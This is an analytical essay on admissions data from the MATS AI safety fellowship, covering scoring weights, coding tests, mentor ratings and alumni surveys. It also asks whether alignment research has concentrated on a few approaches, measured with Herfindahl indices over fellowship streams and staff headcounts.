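Choosing the theory track doesn't seem to have hurt applicants' chances much. Mentors ranked 10.9% of the people who selected it, compared with 8.7% of those who selected the empirical track. Offers went to 5.2% of the people who selected theory and 6.4% of those who selected empirical work. Many people selected both, so these figures can't show how applicants who selected only theory did. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who had selected the empirical track.

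### A discount for experience in other fields

For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering makes up 50% of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Relevance is 1.0 if an applicant's research experience is directly related to the streams they are interested in, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

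MATS uses a scale from 0 to 4, but the effect is easier to see on a ten-point scale. Two applicants might both get 7 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. The first, an outstanding researcher in a distant field, gets 9 for research skills, while the second, a fair researcher with direct experience, gets 6.

| | Distant field, research skills 9 | Direct experience, research skills 6 |
|---|---|---|
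| Research skills after the discount | 9 × 0.60 = 5.4 | 6 × 1.0 = 6.0 |
| Research part of the score | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| Technical execution | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Soft skills | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| **Total** | **6.2** | **6.5** |

Without the discount, the first applicant would lead by 8.0 to 6.5. A perfect 10 in a distant field counts for no more than a 6 with direct experience.

Some discount for distant experience is reasonable because a fellowship lasts only about twelve weeks, and a person who has run similar experiments before can start sooner. But the rubric measures relevance against the streams on offer, so experience in an approach that no mentor represents will probably count as distant, however good the research was. The discount therefore passes the mentors' current mix of interests on to the next group of researchers.

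MATS chose all these weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* later compared them with alternatives using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom they didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Other discounts improved the AUC by at most 0.01, and the analysis concluded that the existing ones were essentially optimal.

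That conclusion is too strong. The alternative weights for distant experience ran only from 0.40 to 0.70, so nobody tested what would happen without a discount. The comparison also covered only people who had reached the streams, most of whom had passed a score that already included the discount. And it tested whether the score matched mentors' preferences. Mentors may well prefer people with directly relevant experience, but that doesn't show whether those people do better research.

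The whole score predicts mentors' choices moderately well. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, its AUC is 0.82 among everyone who selected the empirical track. That figure is inflated because applicants eliminated by the score had almost no chance of impressing a mentor. Among those who reached the streams, the AUC is 0.68. The cut-off was also less strict than the written summary suggests. The table shows that 16% to 31% of applicants in each of the three lowest-scoring fifths got through, some by special routes, while the summary says that essentially none did.

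### Who appealed to the mentors

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* welcomes applicants at all levels of experience and says they don't need to have worked on AI safety. But in a January call for applications, MATS (2026) described an ideal applicant who knows the field about as well as someone who has taken a BlueDot Impact course, and who generally has postgraduate-level research experience. In the admissions data, applicants who were more familiar with the field were more likely to succeed.

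One question asked applicants to put several risks from AI in order, and a score from 0 to 100 measured how closely their answer matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score. Mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth, and the share rose through 5.3%, 8.4% and 10.5% to 15.1% in the highest. What applicants believed about the risks was more informative than the number of kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, which predicted almost nothing (an AUC of 0.53).

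Mentors' own choices also followed this pattern, although the written summary attributes most of it to the earlier stages. The AUC for the risk ordering was 0.65 among all applicants and still 0.61 among empirical applicants who reached the streams. This doesn't mean mentors rejected people for disagreeing, because someone who has read widely about AI safety will tend both to know the usual ordering and to write a better application. An applicant who has thought hard about the risks and reached an unusual conclusion would lose marks on the question, as would one who hasn't thought about them.

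An applicant's referees also mattered. Applicants could name up to two, and MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI model to sort the referees by type.

| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked, with this type | Ranked, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
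| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The summary groups government referees with those associated with worse chances, but the table shows that applicants with government referees had better chances. The first row also exaggerates the gap a little, because the people without a safety referee include 412 applicants with no classified referee, many of whom left the process early. Leaving these out raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, and the gap is still more than twofold. This fits what employers told MATS about trusting the opinion of colleagues they know, but people with safety referees had usually worked in the field already and may have been stronger applicants.

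Returning applicants also did better. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, even though the two groups had almost the same average score (2.51 and 2.44 out of 4). Returning applicants may have improved in ways the score doesn't measure, or become better known to the mentors. Weak applicants may also be less likely to reapply.

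The clearest case of personal knowledge outweighing the score involves a mentor who runs a separate selection process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* shows that 14 of that mentor's trainees failed the second stage, but eight of them still got onto a stream's list, mostly through the mentor's own process. None of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed at the same stage and had no special route got onto a list. The mentor had seen the trainees work, so the decision may have been better informed than the rubric score. But equally able applicants whom the mentor had never met had no comparable second chance.

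Mentors also tended to choose applicants who did well on the research-taste test. MATS reports that mentors ranked 47% of the 55 people who exceeded expectations on the test, compared with 12% of the 50 who fell below them. The test measured something that the main score didn't, since the two had a correlation of only 0.03. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent relationship.) Another 24 people, whom MATS caught misusing AI tools, averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. Mentors ranked only three of these 24, which suggests that they took the cheating into account. The cheaters' high scores also suggest that a written test of taste won't stay informative for long unless somebody watches people take it.

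### Mentors in different areas want different people

If every mentor wanted the same kind of person, admissions would narrow the range of people entering the field under any rubric. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* grouped the empirical streams by subject and estimated how much each skill affected an applicant's chances with the other skills held constant.

| Streams | Research skills, after the discount | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
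|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| AI control and oversight | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

Each figure shows the effect of a one standard deviation improvement, roughly the gap between an average applicant and a clearly above-average one. A value of 0 means no effect, 0.69 means the odds of a mentor ranking the applicant double, and 1.16 means they roughly triple. Interpretability mentors strongly favoured mathematicians and experienced researchers. Control and oversight mentors preferred software engineers with good soft skills. According to the written summary, control and oversight mentors also marked applicants down heavily for mathematics, but the figure in the table is small and positive.

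These estimates are rough. Mentors in each group ranked only 41 to 60 people, and the calculation used only the roughly half of applicants who had complete scores. The surprising penalty for soft skills in evaluations streams could easily be due to chance. The five skills together predicted interpretability mentors' choices much better (an AUC of 0.84) than evaluations mentors' choices (0.67). Evaluations mentors were apparently looking for something the rubric doesn't capture.

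This variety among mentors works against narrowing, but the common score limits its effect. Mathematics makes up only 7% of that score (0.35 × 0.20), although it mattered most to interpretability mentors. An applicant with 10 for mathematics and 4 for each kind of engineering gets 5.2 for technical execution, while an applicant with 4 for mathematics and 8 for each kind of engineering gets 7.2. The first applicant could be eliminated before any mentor reads the application, even if they are the person an interpretability mentor wants.

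When MATS fitted the weights to all the mentors' choices together, mathematics got 23% and machine-learning engineering, which now has 17.5%, got nothing. The new weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, which is within the margin of error, and the zero is unreliable because machine-learning and software skills overlap so much. Still, the official score seems to favour engineering more than the mentors do. MATS suggested showing each group of streams its own score as advice.

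### The coding test

After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to check more applicants' software engineering ability in advance. For its seventh to ninth cohorts, from winter 2024–25 to early 2026, it used a standard assessment from CodeSignal, a company that sells online programming tests. In 2025, MATS told applicants that each stream decided whether to require a coding screen.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admissions and then with mentors' ratings of the people admitted.

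| Cohort | Applicants in the comparison | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8th | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9th | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants with high coding scores were much more likely to get in, but mentors rated them no higher than other fellows. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The average correlation between coding scores and mentor ratings is about −0.09, and with 198 fellows in total, the margin of error is around 0.15 either way. Among fellows, the data are therefore compatible with a weak negative relationship or none, but hardly with a clearly positive one.

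The difficulty is that mentors rate only the people who got in, most of whom had good coding scores. Height is a poor guide to who is the best player in a professional basketball team for a similar reason, since nearly everyone in the team is tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and the spread of scores among fellows is *u* times the spread among applicants, the correlation among fellows is:

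*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If the true correlation is 0.30 and fellows' scores vary half as much as applicants' do, the formula gives a correlation among fellows of 0.15 ÷ √0.9325, or about 0.16. A moderately useful test would look about half as useful as it is.

This simple kind of range restriction can't push a correlation below zero, and 0.16 is still higher than the three cohorts suggest. But MATS also selects on research experience, references and other criteria, and selecting on several traits at once lowers the correlation more, because someone who gets in with a mediocre coding score must usually have been very good at something else.

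In an invented example, applicants score 1, 2 or 3 for both coding and judgement, and all nine combinations are equally common. Their research quality equals their coding score plus three times their judgement score. Among all applicants, coding and research quality correlate at 0.32, so coding does help. A fellowship admits everyone whose two scores add up to at least 5.

| Coding | Judgement | Research quality |
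|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |

Among the people admitted, the weaker coders average 11 for research quality and the stronger ones 10.5. The correlation between coding and research quality is now −0.19, about what MATS found in its eighth cohort, even though the test was useful for choosing these people.

The CodeSignal results therefore can't show whether the test is useful, because either a useful or a useless test could have produced them. If MATS stopped screening applicants with the test and admitted people who could barely program, a positive correlation might well appear. To find out, MATS would have to admit some promising applicants without looking at their coding scores and see how they did.

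In 2026, MATS used a special route to advance 14 people with top coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. This comparison provides almost no evidence about the coding test, because the first group already had an average overall score of 2.55, compared with 0.06 for the second.

A better reason to doubt the test's value comes from MATS, which used its own version in 2026. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the test to the main score raised the AUC for mentors' choices only from 0.677 to 0.688. That gain may be too small to justify the applicants' time. MATS has nevertheless kept testing technical skill. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, all applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advance on the empirical track take one or two assessments of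 research taste and technical implementation. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours.

### What a mentor's rating measures

Testing the signals properly also requires a good measure of research quality, and a mentor's rating is only a partial one. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in all four ratings. Its preferred explanation is the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating, though some fellows may just be better at everything.

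Mentors are also insiders rating fellows whom they or their colleagues picked. Two of the four ratings concern how well a fellow knows the field and shares its goals, so a signal of belonging to the field could predict the ratings without predicting better research. A fellow who thought the mentor's whole agenda was mistaken would find it hard to get top ratings, even if the fellow was right.

For referees, admission and later ratings can be compared, but only in the ninth cohort. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the rest. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having such a referee added no predictive information beyond the reviewers' own scores. Applicants with a referee from university AI research had better-than-average chances of admission in 2026, but fellows with one averaged 7.18, compared with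 7.67 for those without. This might be another selection effect, since applicants without a helpful referee may have needed to be better in other ways.

All the information in an application together leaves most of the variation in mentors' ratings unexplained. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that it explained 8% of the variation in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth, so the "less than 25%" in the summary is wrong for the eighth and ninth. The true figures are probably lower than those in the table, because each calculation fitted several features to only 55 to 67 people. With 67 fellows, nine meaningless features would appear to explain about 14% of the variation by chance.

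Reviewers also grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme, but their grades don't clearly agree with mentors' ratings. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlations between the two are +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 in successive cohorts, and the reviewers' grades have almost no relationship with later publications. Either the reviewers and mentors value different things, or at least one group's scores are mostly noise. Neither would be surprising, because the judges in *TASTE* disagreed about research proposals to a similar degree.

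Publications depend less on one person's opinion. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that application features predicted who would publish after the programme with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, and that the best predictor in the later cohorts was having published before. These figures are too high because the predictions were tested on the same people used to make them, with only 21 to 87 fellows per cohort. Past papers probably do predict future papers, but counting papers doesn't measure whether they address good questions. A fellowship that selected mainly on publications would favour people who can turn an idea into a paper quickly.

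The most independent check uses a five-hour take-home test in research engineering, which a group of mentors led by Anthropic and OpenAI designed separately from MATS's rubric. Among the 87 people who completed it in 2026, the main admissions score correlated with the result at only +0.05 and the CodeSignal score at +0.15, according to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. Both figures have a margin of error of about 0.2, so neither correlation is clearly different from zero. All 87 had already passed several rounds, so range restriction applies here too. The rubric is also meant to capture more than engineering, but even its separate grades for machine-learning and software engineering correlated with the result at only +0.05 and +0.15.

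Predicting who will do well is hard elsewhere too. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that no applicant metric predicted performance or later research effort in American programmes that train doctors as researchers. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a forum post from early 2023, includes a rare record of one person's judgements in alignment. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people and rated, from memory, how promising each had seemed at a first meeting, then how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Reconstructing the early ratings from memory probably made them look more accurate than they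 were.

MATS may be better at ruling out weak applicants than at finding the best ones. Its analysts largely agree, and describe fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants as mostly guesswork. If so, the discount for distant experience and the risk ordering could matter most for people near the cut-off, where small differences in score decide who goes through but are the least sound basis for the decision.

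Mentors' ratings improved slightly in the ninth cohort, after MATS introduced some central review. Forty per cent of those fellows averaged at least 8 out of 10, compared with 22% to 33% in the previous three cohorts, though the summary reports no visible jump. The rise could come from better selection, stronger applicants or more generous mentors. MATS made the comparison before it had ratings for summer 2026, the first cohort with fully central review.

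### What the alumni report

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni what the fellowship had done for them. The results cover only the 123 who chose to respond. Thirty-two said it improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it strengthened their résumé, 24 said it gave them professional connections and 21 said it gave them a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, although the written summary puts connections and résumés ahead of them. The three answers about contacts and credentials total 75 mentions, but the same person could give more than one.

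The answers support both the view that training builds skill and the view that it serves as a signal to employers. They are also in some tension with the January call for applications, which discouraged people mainly seeking "an academic credential or resume signal". However, a fellow with no interest in a credential may still find it one of the most useful parts of the programme.

The 2025 survey can't show how many alumni work in the field. In one group of 18 respondents, 94% apparently worked for an AI safety organisation and 100% for a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. An earlier survey, from 2024, is clearer. MATS received replies from 72 alumni of the first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%.

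People with good news are more likely to answer such a survey. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't respond were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. The fellowship's website now gives 75% as the share of pre-2026 alumni working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", slightly below its earlier 80%. This figure is plausible, but it uses a broader definition.

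In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of the alumni who answered about a publication thought it "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have existed without MATS. Grouping these two quite different answers makes the programme's effect look larger. Thirty per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests they were determined enough that they might well have entered alignment research anyway.

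MATS could learn more from applicants it didn't admit. In 2026, 63 applicants only made the waiting list even though at least one mentor wanted them. They passed the same screens as the 126 who got offers and probably resemble them more closely than any other group does, so MATS could compare the two groups' later careers and research. The comparison would still favour the fellows, whom mentors usually ranked higher, and some people on the list may have got a place later or gone to another fellowship. But their jobs and papers will be largely public in a year or two, and MATS wouldn't have to turn away good applicants to create a comparison group.

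## Has alignment research become concentrated on a few approaches?

Applicants to MATS in 2026 had to choose from the streams on offer, so the mix of streams limited what the cohort could study. People who worry that the range of research is too narrow, at MATS or in the field as a whole, may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others: fewer approaches exist than before, a smaller share of researchers work on the unusual ones, or projects with different names use much the same methods.

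### Measuring concentration

A field is concentrated if most of its people, projects or money go to a few approaches. Economists use the Herfindahl index, *H*, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works for research too. It is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

*H* is also the chance that two projects picked at random (with the first put back before the second pick) belong to the same approach. If four approaches each have a quarter of the projects, *H* is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. The effective number of approaches is 1/*H*, which here is 4. If one approach grows to 70% and the other three shrink to 10% each, *H* rises to 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9, even though all four approaches still exist.

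MATS sorted its summer 2026 empirical streams into five groups.

| Group | Streams | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 37.1% | 0.138 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 31.4% | 0.099 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 22.9% | 0.052 |
| Security | 2 | 5.7% | 0.003 |
| Other | 1 | 2.9% | 0.001 |
| **Total** | **35** | **100%** | **0.293** |

The effective number is 1 ÷ 0.293, or about 3.4, out of a possible 5.

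Small changes to the data hardly affect this result. One stream works on both interpretability and control, and MATS put it in both groups, so the 35 entries represent 34 streams. Counting it once gives 3.4 or 3.5, depending on which group it is placed in. MATS was also unsure how to classify three of the evaluations streams. Moving two of them to security and one to control gives 3.6.

The table also leaves out Neel Nanda, who selects fellows through a separate process. Adding his as a ninth interpretability stream barely changes the index, but streams differ in size. Nanda supervised 10 of the 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24, so interpretability's share of fellows could well be larger than its share of streams.

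The choice of categories matters much more. Splitting control and oversight into two groups, of seven and six streams, would raise the effective number from 3.4 to 4.5 without any change in the research. The table also excludes the theory, policy and governance tracks. The figure of 3.4 therefore can't show by itself whether MATS is narrow, and is useful mainly for comparison with another count that uses the same categories.

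### MATS from 2023 to 2026

In summer 2023, about a third of MATS fellows' final projects were evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and about a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. Six months later, 52% of the winter cohort's presentations featured interpretability, according to a review for MATS by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Interpretability took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium.

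For the same cohort, 37% of talks featured mechanistic interpretability, a narrower category, and MATS elsewhere put interpretability of all kinds at 44% of fellows' research. A talk can feature interpretability without being mainly about it, so comparing the 52% for talks with a later count of fellows would exaggerate any decline.

MATS already thought its share of mechanistic interpretability was too high, and planned to reduce it and increase evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Rocket and colleagues noted that a programme with about 60 fellows, in a field of about 500 technical researchers, could accidentally steer the whole field if it backed too many mentors with one style of research.

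The table shows what happened next. Its last column gives the effective number of approaches, counting only interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control, so the maximum is 3.

| Cohort | What the shares measure | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Other | Effective number, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 2.4 |
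| Summer 2024 | planned research | 35% | 17% | 27% | 21% | 2.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | fellows | 23% | 22% | 31% | 23% | 2.9 |
| Summer 2026 | empirical streams | 23% | 31% | 37% | 9% | 2.9 |

Interpretability's share fell by about half within a year, while that of oversight and control nearly doubled. By winter 2024–25, MATS had spread its places fairly evenly over the three main approaches, and they seem to have stayed that way. The rows measure different things, so small differences between them mean little, but the last two cohorts can be compared more closely. The three groups had 7, 8 and 11 mentors in winter 2024–25 and 8, 11 and 13 streams in summer 2026, and both sets of numbers give an effective number of 2.9.

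Comparing the figures for winter 2024–25 and summer 2026 directly would wrongly suggest a sharp narrowing. The effective number for mentors falls from 4.7 to 3.4, but the earlier figure covers all five of the cohort's tracks, including 12 mentors in governance and "agency", while the later one covers only empirical streams.

For winter 2024–25, MATS had twelve advisers rate 87 people who wanted to be mentors. It generally accepted those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and filled some places with people rated between 5 and 7 to add variety. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability candidates and 11 of the 18 in oversight and control. The effective number of approaches was 4.8 among the candidates and 4.7 among the accepted mentors. Selection therefore changed which approach was largest but barely changed the overall spread. The effective number was lower among fellows, at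 4.4, because governance mentors took few fellows.

The share of fellows working outside the main three approaches is harder to track. In winter 2024–25 it was 18 of the 77 MATS fellows (23%), with eight in governance and ten in agency. MATS uses "agency" for work on ideal agents and how they interact, including agent foundations, cooperative AI and value learning (how an AI system could learn what people want). In 2026, 15% of offers went to people who hadn't selected the empirical track. Others selected it along with other tracks and may have ended up outside it, so these figures don't establish that the share fell.

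Shares can also mislead when a programme is growing. For summer 2024, MATS planned to cut interpretability's share from 44% to 35%, but it also expanded the cohort to about 90 fellows. If it kept to the plan, the number of people doing interpretability rose from about 28 to about 32. That number fell to 18 the following winter, but cohorts then grew again, to 98 fellows in summer 2025, according to MATS (2025), and about 120 in 2026. In a cohort of 120, a 23% share is about 28 people, as many as were doing interpretability when MATS considered it too dominant.

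### The field as a whole

MATS is only one programme. The most detailed headcount of the wider field is McAleese's 2025 list of technical organisations, which also categorises each one. The rows for active organisations add up to 624 people, four more than McAleese's stated total.

| Category | Organisations | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 16 | 210 | 34% |
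| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 1% |
| Eight other categories | 9 | 30 | 5% |

The four largest categories have 82% of the staff, and the effective number of approaches is 5.0 out of a possible 17. However, the largest category, "miscellaneous", isn't really an approach. McAleese used it mostly for experimental work that covers several areas or is hard to classify, such as scalable oversight and resistance to jailbreaks. If all 210 people in it did interpretability, the effective number would be 3.0. If no two of them shared an approach with each other or anyone else, it would be nearly 12. The true number is surely somewhere in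 between, a range that includes both a narrow field and a fairly varied one.

Another problem is that the list gives each organisation only one category. It puts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, although the company also hires for oversight and control, and all 50 at the UK AI Security Institute under evaluations. AI control has only 11 people in the list, even though control and oversight together make up the largest group of streams at MATS, probably because most people who work on control are in organisations that McAleese put in other categories.

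Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, classifies research agendas instead of organisations. Its reviewers read that year's papers, forum posts and social media, spending about two hours on each entry. They tried to include early and obscure ideas, but admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. The review therefore probably makes the field look more concentrated on publishable experiments than it is.

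The field can also look more or less narrow depending on whether evaluations are counted as one approach or several. The *Shallow Review* divides them into 12 agendas, with 183 papers in total. The largest is red teaming, with 57 papers, followed by tests of general capabilities, with 34. Tests of whether a model hides its true abilities have 9, and tests of whether it can copy itself to other computers have 3. The 12 agendas have an effective number of 6.1, higher than the figure for McAleese's whole list.

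Research can also be sorted by the problem it is meant to solve. The *Shallow Review* links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to corrigibility, the problem of building a capable system that doesn't resist correction or shutdown. This could be a real gap in corrigibility research, but an agenda may have one researcher or a hundred, so the 24 agendas could have fewer researchers in total than the six.

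Counts of papers and organisations are particularly uninformative about the big AI companies, which don't publish everything and seldom say how many people work on what. For five of them, Arb Research gives only upper limits on the share of staff in safety teams, from under 5% at one company to under 1% at another. These limits can't be used to work out how many people work on each approach.

### Have approaches disappeared?

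The available lists suggest that the number of approaches has grown. At the end of 2020, the organisations on McAleese's list fell into four categories: agent foundations, the safety of reinforcement learning, the safety of language models, and miscellaneous. By 2025 there were 17 categories, including the original four. Interpretability, evaluations and AI control, which now dominate the largest fellowship, first appeared on the list after 2020.

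This method is biased towards showing growth, because McAleese compiled the list in 2025 using categories that made sense then. An approach that everyone had abandoned by 2020 would probably not have a category, although the list does include three organisations that closed or left technical research in 2024. The method also dates an approach from the founding of an organisation that specialises in it, but people were doing interpretability inside larger organisations before then.

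The yearly reviews can't easily correct for this. The 2025 reviewers started from the previous year's list of agendas but restructured it to follow changes in the field, so a rise or fall in the number of agendas could come from how they sorted them. The reviews are also not fully independent of the headcount, since McAleese co-wrote the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024). Still, neither source supports the claim that fewer approaches exist than five years ago.

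### How small are the rare approaches?

There is better evidence that some approaches, most clearly agent foundations, now have a smaller share of the field. The table shows the total of McAleese's staff estimates for organisations active at the end of each year, or in September for 2025.

| Year | Agent foundations staff | All technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 154 | 7.8% |
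| 2023 | 18 | 542 | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 8 | 624 | 1.3% |

Between 2020 and 2023, the number of people working in agent foundations rose by half, but their share of the field fell by more than half. After 2023 the number fell too, entirely because MIRI's move to advocacy took ten people off the list.

As with McAleese's growth rates, the figures for earlier years are rough. They also leave out independent researchers, and the result depends on one organisation, MIRI. Some of its former staff may have continued the same research elsewhere. But the fall in share is large, and the share would still have fallen if MIRI were still doing technical work, since 18 people out of 634 is under 3%. The LessWrong guide to fellowships estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, which also suggests theory is a small part of the field.

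This kind of work seems to be more common in MATS than in alignment jobs. In winter 2024–25, 13% of MATS fellows were in its agency track. The nearest equivalents on McAleese's list are agent foundations, multi-agent alignment and value learning, which together have 22 people, or 3.5% of the staff. The categories don't match exactly, and some people in the miscellaneous group may belong in these three, but even double that share would be below 13%. Fellows in the agency track may therefore have had a harder time finding a job in the area they trained for.

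### Different names for the same methods

These counts all sort work by agenda, organisation or problem, so none can test whether researchers use the same methods under different names. Steering vectors are a good example of this overlap. ARENA's participants learn to add them to a model's internal activity. The *Shallow Review* lists them as a tool of "pragmatic interpretability", but it also has a separate agenda for steering models while they run. Two researchers could write almost the same code and appear under different headings, depending on whether they wanted to understand the model or change its behaviour.

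Fellowship projects overlap in the same way. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at the University of California, Berkeley, looks for internal signs of deception and power-seeking so that a "circuit breaker" can stop the model before it acts. SPAR tags it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. An analyst could count this project once under its main tag, once under each of the three tags, or as a third of a project under each, and would get a different *H* with each method. The same choice arises in Garg's analysis, which assigns research themes to projects from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp.

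A research area can also keep its name while its methods change. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now picks specific safety problems where its skills give it an advantage and judges its progress by experiment. A count of research by area name would not show this change.

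Measuring how common this is would require labelling each project twice, once by aim and once by main method, and calculating *H* for both. Suppose there are six projects, two each in interpretability, evaluations and control, so the effective number of aims is 3. If five of the six train simple classifiers on a model's internal activity and the sixth uses a mathematical proof, the effective number of methods is only 1.4. The field would then be more fragile than it looks from a list of agendas, because a single discovery that such classifiers fail on more capable models would damage five projects with three different aims.

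## Do training and hiring cause the concentration?

Most places at the largest fellowship go to interpretability, evaluations and oversight, and agent foundations has a much smaller share of the field than it had in 2020. Training programmes and employers could have caused this by choosing people who do the popular kinds of work. But the same thing would happen if researchers gave up on problems where they were making no progress, if AI companies and funders chose the topics, or if the popular approaches worked better. All of these would lead to similar counts of who works on what, but they would differ in what changed first and for whom.

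| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| People abandon problems where they make no visible progress | Newcomers' varied interests narrow over the years, whether or not they joined a programme |
| Programmes steer newcomers | Admitted applicants change topic more than similar applicants who just missed a place |
| Companies and funders set the topics | Jobs and grants shift first, and courses follow |
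| A close social network favours its own ideas | Equally good work by outsiders gets less attention |
| The popular approaches work better | Outsiders adopt them too, and people leave when results disappoint |

### Alice and Bob

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, blamed a mixture of abandoned problems and poor recruitment. He compared most research in the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

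In Wentworth's example, two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, join MATS or AI Safety Camp, or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could fool the people and sensors checking on it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a hard question. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is difficult, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him.

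Research can become concentrated on Bob's problem, debate, without anyone being prejudiced against Alice's. Suppose 100 people start on each problem, and each year 60% of those working on debate stay, but only 30% of those working on Alice's problem do. After three years, about 22 people remain on debate and 3 on Alice's problem. Nearly nine in ten of those left work on debate, although nobody has switched to it.

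Wentworth thought that many newcomers don't get as far as Alice. Carol, a third character, notices the hardest part of the same problem, sees nowhere to start, and turns within seconds to something easier, a choice she later rationalizes. Wentworth traced this to recruitment. He argued that effective altruism's student clubs had been the main way into alignment, and that they attracted fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lacked the technical knowledge to see where to start. He recommended recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a mostly separate community.

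Wentworth says he takes it as given in the post that most alignment research is misdirected, and that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob therefore explains how a field could narrow, but it can't show whether the narrowing did any harm.

Critics replied that ease is a good reason to choose a problem. One, who gave the post −4 points in a later LessWrong review, wrote that much of what Wentworth dismissed was correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort is likely to produce. If Alice can't make progress, she is right to leave, and someone who spends ten years on a hopeless problem helps nobody. But how tractable a problem looks depends on how long people try. If it needs three years and everyone gives it three months, they will all report that it is intractable, and a system of short fellowships and grants will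 never reveal the mistake.

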